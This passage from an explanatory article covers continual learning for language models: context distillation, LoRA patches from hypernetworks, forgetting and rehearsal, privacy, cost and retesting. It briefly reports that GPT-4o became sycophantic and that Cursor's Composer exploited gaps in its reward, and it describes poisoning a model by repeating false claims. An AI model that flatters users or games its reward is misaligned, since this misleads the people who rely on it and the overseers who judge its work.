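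Recall of the facts also depended on whether the question matched the format of the training text. In a test with 100 facts, Qwen3.8-27B answered every question correctly when the wording and layout matched its training. When the same questions came through the chat template, it got 30% right, compared with 80% when the fact was in the prompt.

Context distillation works better. It trains a model to answer without a document or an instruction as it did with that text in its context, much as Wallace and colleagues did with their extra instruction. In symbols, training minimises the difference between these two distributions:

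p(answer | question, document; original weights) and p(answer | question; new weights)

Saka used this method to teach Qwen3-8B hidden rules about groups of three numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.83 with the rule in its weights and 0.84 with the rule in its prompt. Its maths score hardly changed. However, following a classification rule is easier than recalling a long document.

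SEAL, a method from 2025, has the model write its own fine-tuning data. Saka groups this approach with context distillation. Lampinen and colleagues had likewise found that fine-tuning worked better when a model first rephrased the facts and wrote out their consequences. The weight changes SEAL makes last as long as someone keeps the trained version, and affect every request that uses it.

Training a separate version for every document is slow. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to produce the weight changes directly. This network, called a hypernetwork, receives the document after the main model has processed it, and returns a small patch in under a second. The main model's original weights stay the same. For each matrix that the patch affects, the software uses:

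patched W = W + α × B × A

B and A are thin matrices, and α sets the strength of the patch. This format is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, but if B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain only 64,000 numbers.

The museum could turn its history into a patch once, then use the patch to answer every visitor's question without putting the history in the context. The patch would affect only requests that load it, and the museum could switch it off. On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, the patched model performed 82.5% as well as the same model with the passage in its context.

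Charakorn and colleagues also hid a four-digit number in long stretches of irrelevant text. The patched model, a Gemma with about two billion weights, almost always found the number in texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, although its context window held only 8,000. Reading a 128,000-token text in context required more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, while the patch required less than 50 megabytes.

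*Internalizer* (2026) applied the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With a patch for a document of up to 4,096 tokens that the hypernetwork had never seen, the model's first choice for the next token was correct 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the patch. The patch therefore removed roughly 60% of the errors.

At every step of that test, software gave the model the correct earlier tokens, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. The test also measured how well the model reproduced a document, not how well it answered questions about the document. Names and dates, which a museum would care about most, are often the hardest tokens to guess. *Internalizer* presents the system as a basis for further training on real tasks, not as a finished model.

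### Forgetting

Removable patches avoid the hardest part of continual learning, in which a model has to keep adding to what it knows. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B. The model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then to answer questions about biology, with 500 training examples for each.

Methods that don't change the weights can also cause forgetting. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the system prompt, raised the finance score by almost 40%. After the biology stage, nearly all of that gain was gone, because GEPA had rewritten the prompt to suit biology and it no longer suited finance.

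Only one method, a form of self-distillation, finished with scores at or above the starting level in all three subjects. At each stage, the previous version of the model served as a teacher, which helped keep the new version from changing too much.

The same stability caused trouble when facts changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and trained the model on facts that had changed. Distillation methods struggled to replace the old facts, a failure the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing". GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, handled changed facts better but was sensitive to errors in the reward. A museum that changed its opening hours every season would need a model that could drop the old hours without forgetting the museum's history.

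Rehearsal, which mixes some old training material into each new round, helps a model keep much more of what it learned earlier. In one experiment in *In-Cell Learning*, after five later updates, a model had kept 19.3% of what it learned in its first update without rehearsal and 84.8% with it. But learning got harder over time. In a six-update run with an 8-billion-weight model, the score on newly taught facts fell from 0.761 for the first update to 0.376 for the last, although the model kept nearly everything from earlier updates.

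Rehearsal also requires the developer to keep old material. This is simple for published manuals but awkward for private chats. If a user deletes a conversation and the developer has promised to leave it out of future training, the developer can't use it for rehearsal.

### Bad input and private input

If a model trained on everything it read and every user got the new weights, an attacker could spread a false statement about the museum by repeating it from many accounts or putting it on web pages the model was likely to read.

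The GPT-4o update and Cursor's reward problems happened without any attacker. Ordinary ratings may have made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and routine training led Composer to exploit gaps in its reward. Someone deliberately looking for such gaps might do more damage. Cursor trains on large batches, so one programmer's feedback has little influence. This offers some protection, but it also means the model learns little from one programmer's good advice.

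Resetting the weights after each document, as Saka did, limits a poisoned document's effect to the session in which the model reads it. Separate patches have a similar advantage, since a false date in the museum's patch doesn't affect other organisations' chatbots, which don't load that patch.

Shared weights could also expose private information, such as an employee's remarks about an exhibition that the museum hasn't announced. A separate patch would keep those details within the museum. The company could delete the patch on request, but would have to protect it as carefully as the chats.

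Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. That would let an organisation's programmers benefit from one another's feedback, though Cursor would have more versions to store and test.

### Cost and testing

Updating weights during use requires extra computation, because the software has to calculate gradients as well as predictions. In Saka's experiments, reading a document with updates took 1.34 to 1.49 times as long as reading it with fixed weights. A provider whose servers were already busy would need roughly 34% to 49% more servers for that work.

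After an update, the keys and values stored in the key-value cache no longer exactly match what the new weights would produce. Saka recomputed the recent context for every new piece of text. Rannen-Triki and colleagues kept the older keys and values, which saved computation and worked about as well in their tests. If a provider used separate patches for each customer, two customers with the same system prompt might no longer be able to share a cache.

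When a deployed model's weights change, earlier safety reviews and other tests no longer describe the running model. *In-Cell Learning* treats this as a bigger problem than the computing time that updates take. Its method uses the rounding in a compressed model file. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 levels, so a range of nearby values rounds to the same level. Training moves each weight only within its range, so rounding the updated weights gives back the original file exactly.

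The museum's technicians could then prove they still had the original file, but they couldn't assume the updated model was as safe. *In-Cell Learning* states that the original model's test results don't apply to the updated one, because the updated weights behave differently. Over six successive updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 13.7 percentage points.

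Developers can retest each new version, as Cursor does before every release. This works when a company has one new version every few hours. If a million users each had weights that changed after every conversation, nobody could give each version a full review, but software could run a short automatic check. Saka proposes such a check before accepting any lasting update, to see whether the model still performs unrelated tasks. A short check could still miss faults, since a much longer review of GPT-4o missed one that it had no specific test for.

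### How close continual learning is

Researchers who are optimistic about continual learning can point to answers to most of these problems. Rehearsal reduces forgetting, separate patches protect other users, and Doc-to-LoRA makes a patch in under a second. *Internalizer* shows that patches can work on a model about 20 times larger than any in earlier work of this kind.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a service that developers can use like an ordinary chat interface. The service saves an agent's past attempts and trains on them in the background, reusing each attempt to learn more from it. On a task with an adversary, updating the weights helped the agent more with later situations than in-context learning did, and caused less forgetting. This is direct evidence for learning in the weights, but it comes from a single task.

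Many supporters also argue that text alone will not be enough. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that prompt-only methods fell short in most of its settings. An exception was work inside web applications, where giving an agent a written playbook improved its performance, as did fine-tuning its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests combining the two approaches. It found that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses experience saved as text.

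Sceptics can reply that each of these results solves one part of the problem under favourable conditions. Doc-to-LoRA makes its patches from documents that somebody has chosen, while a deployed assistant would have to select which of a user's remarks should lead to lasting changes. Rehearsal preserved old facts in *In-Cell Learning*, but the model became worse at learning new ones. None of these experiments tested a model over months of use by people who make mistakes, change their minds and sometimes lie.

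To account for these weaknesses, Saka proposes handling different kinds of information separately. Facts would stay in an external store that the model reads through its context, and lasting changes in behaviour would go into small patches after a check. Updates that adapt a model to a document's style would last only until the document ended. For example, the museum's opening year would stay in a note that an employee could correct, while its house style for labels might go into a patch.
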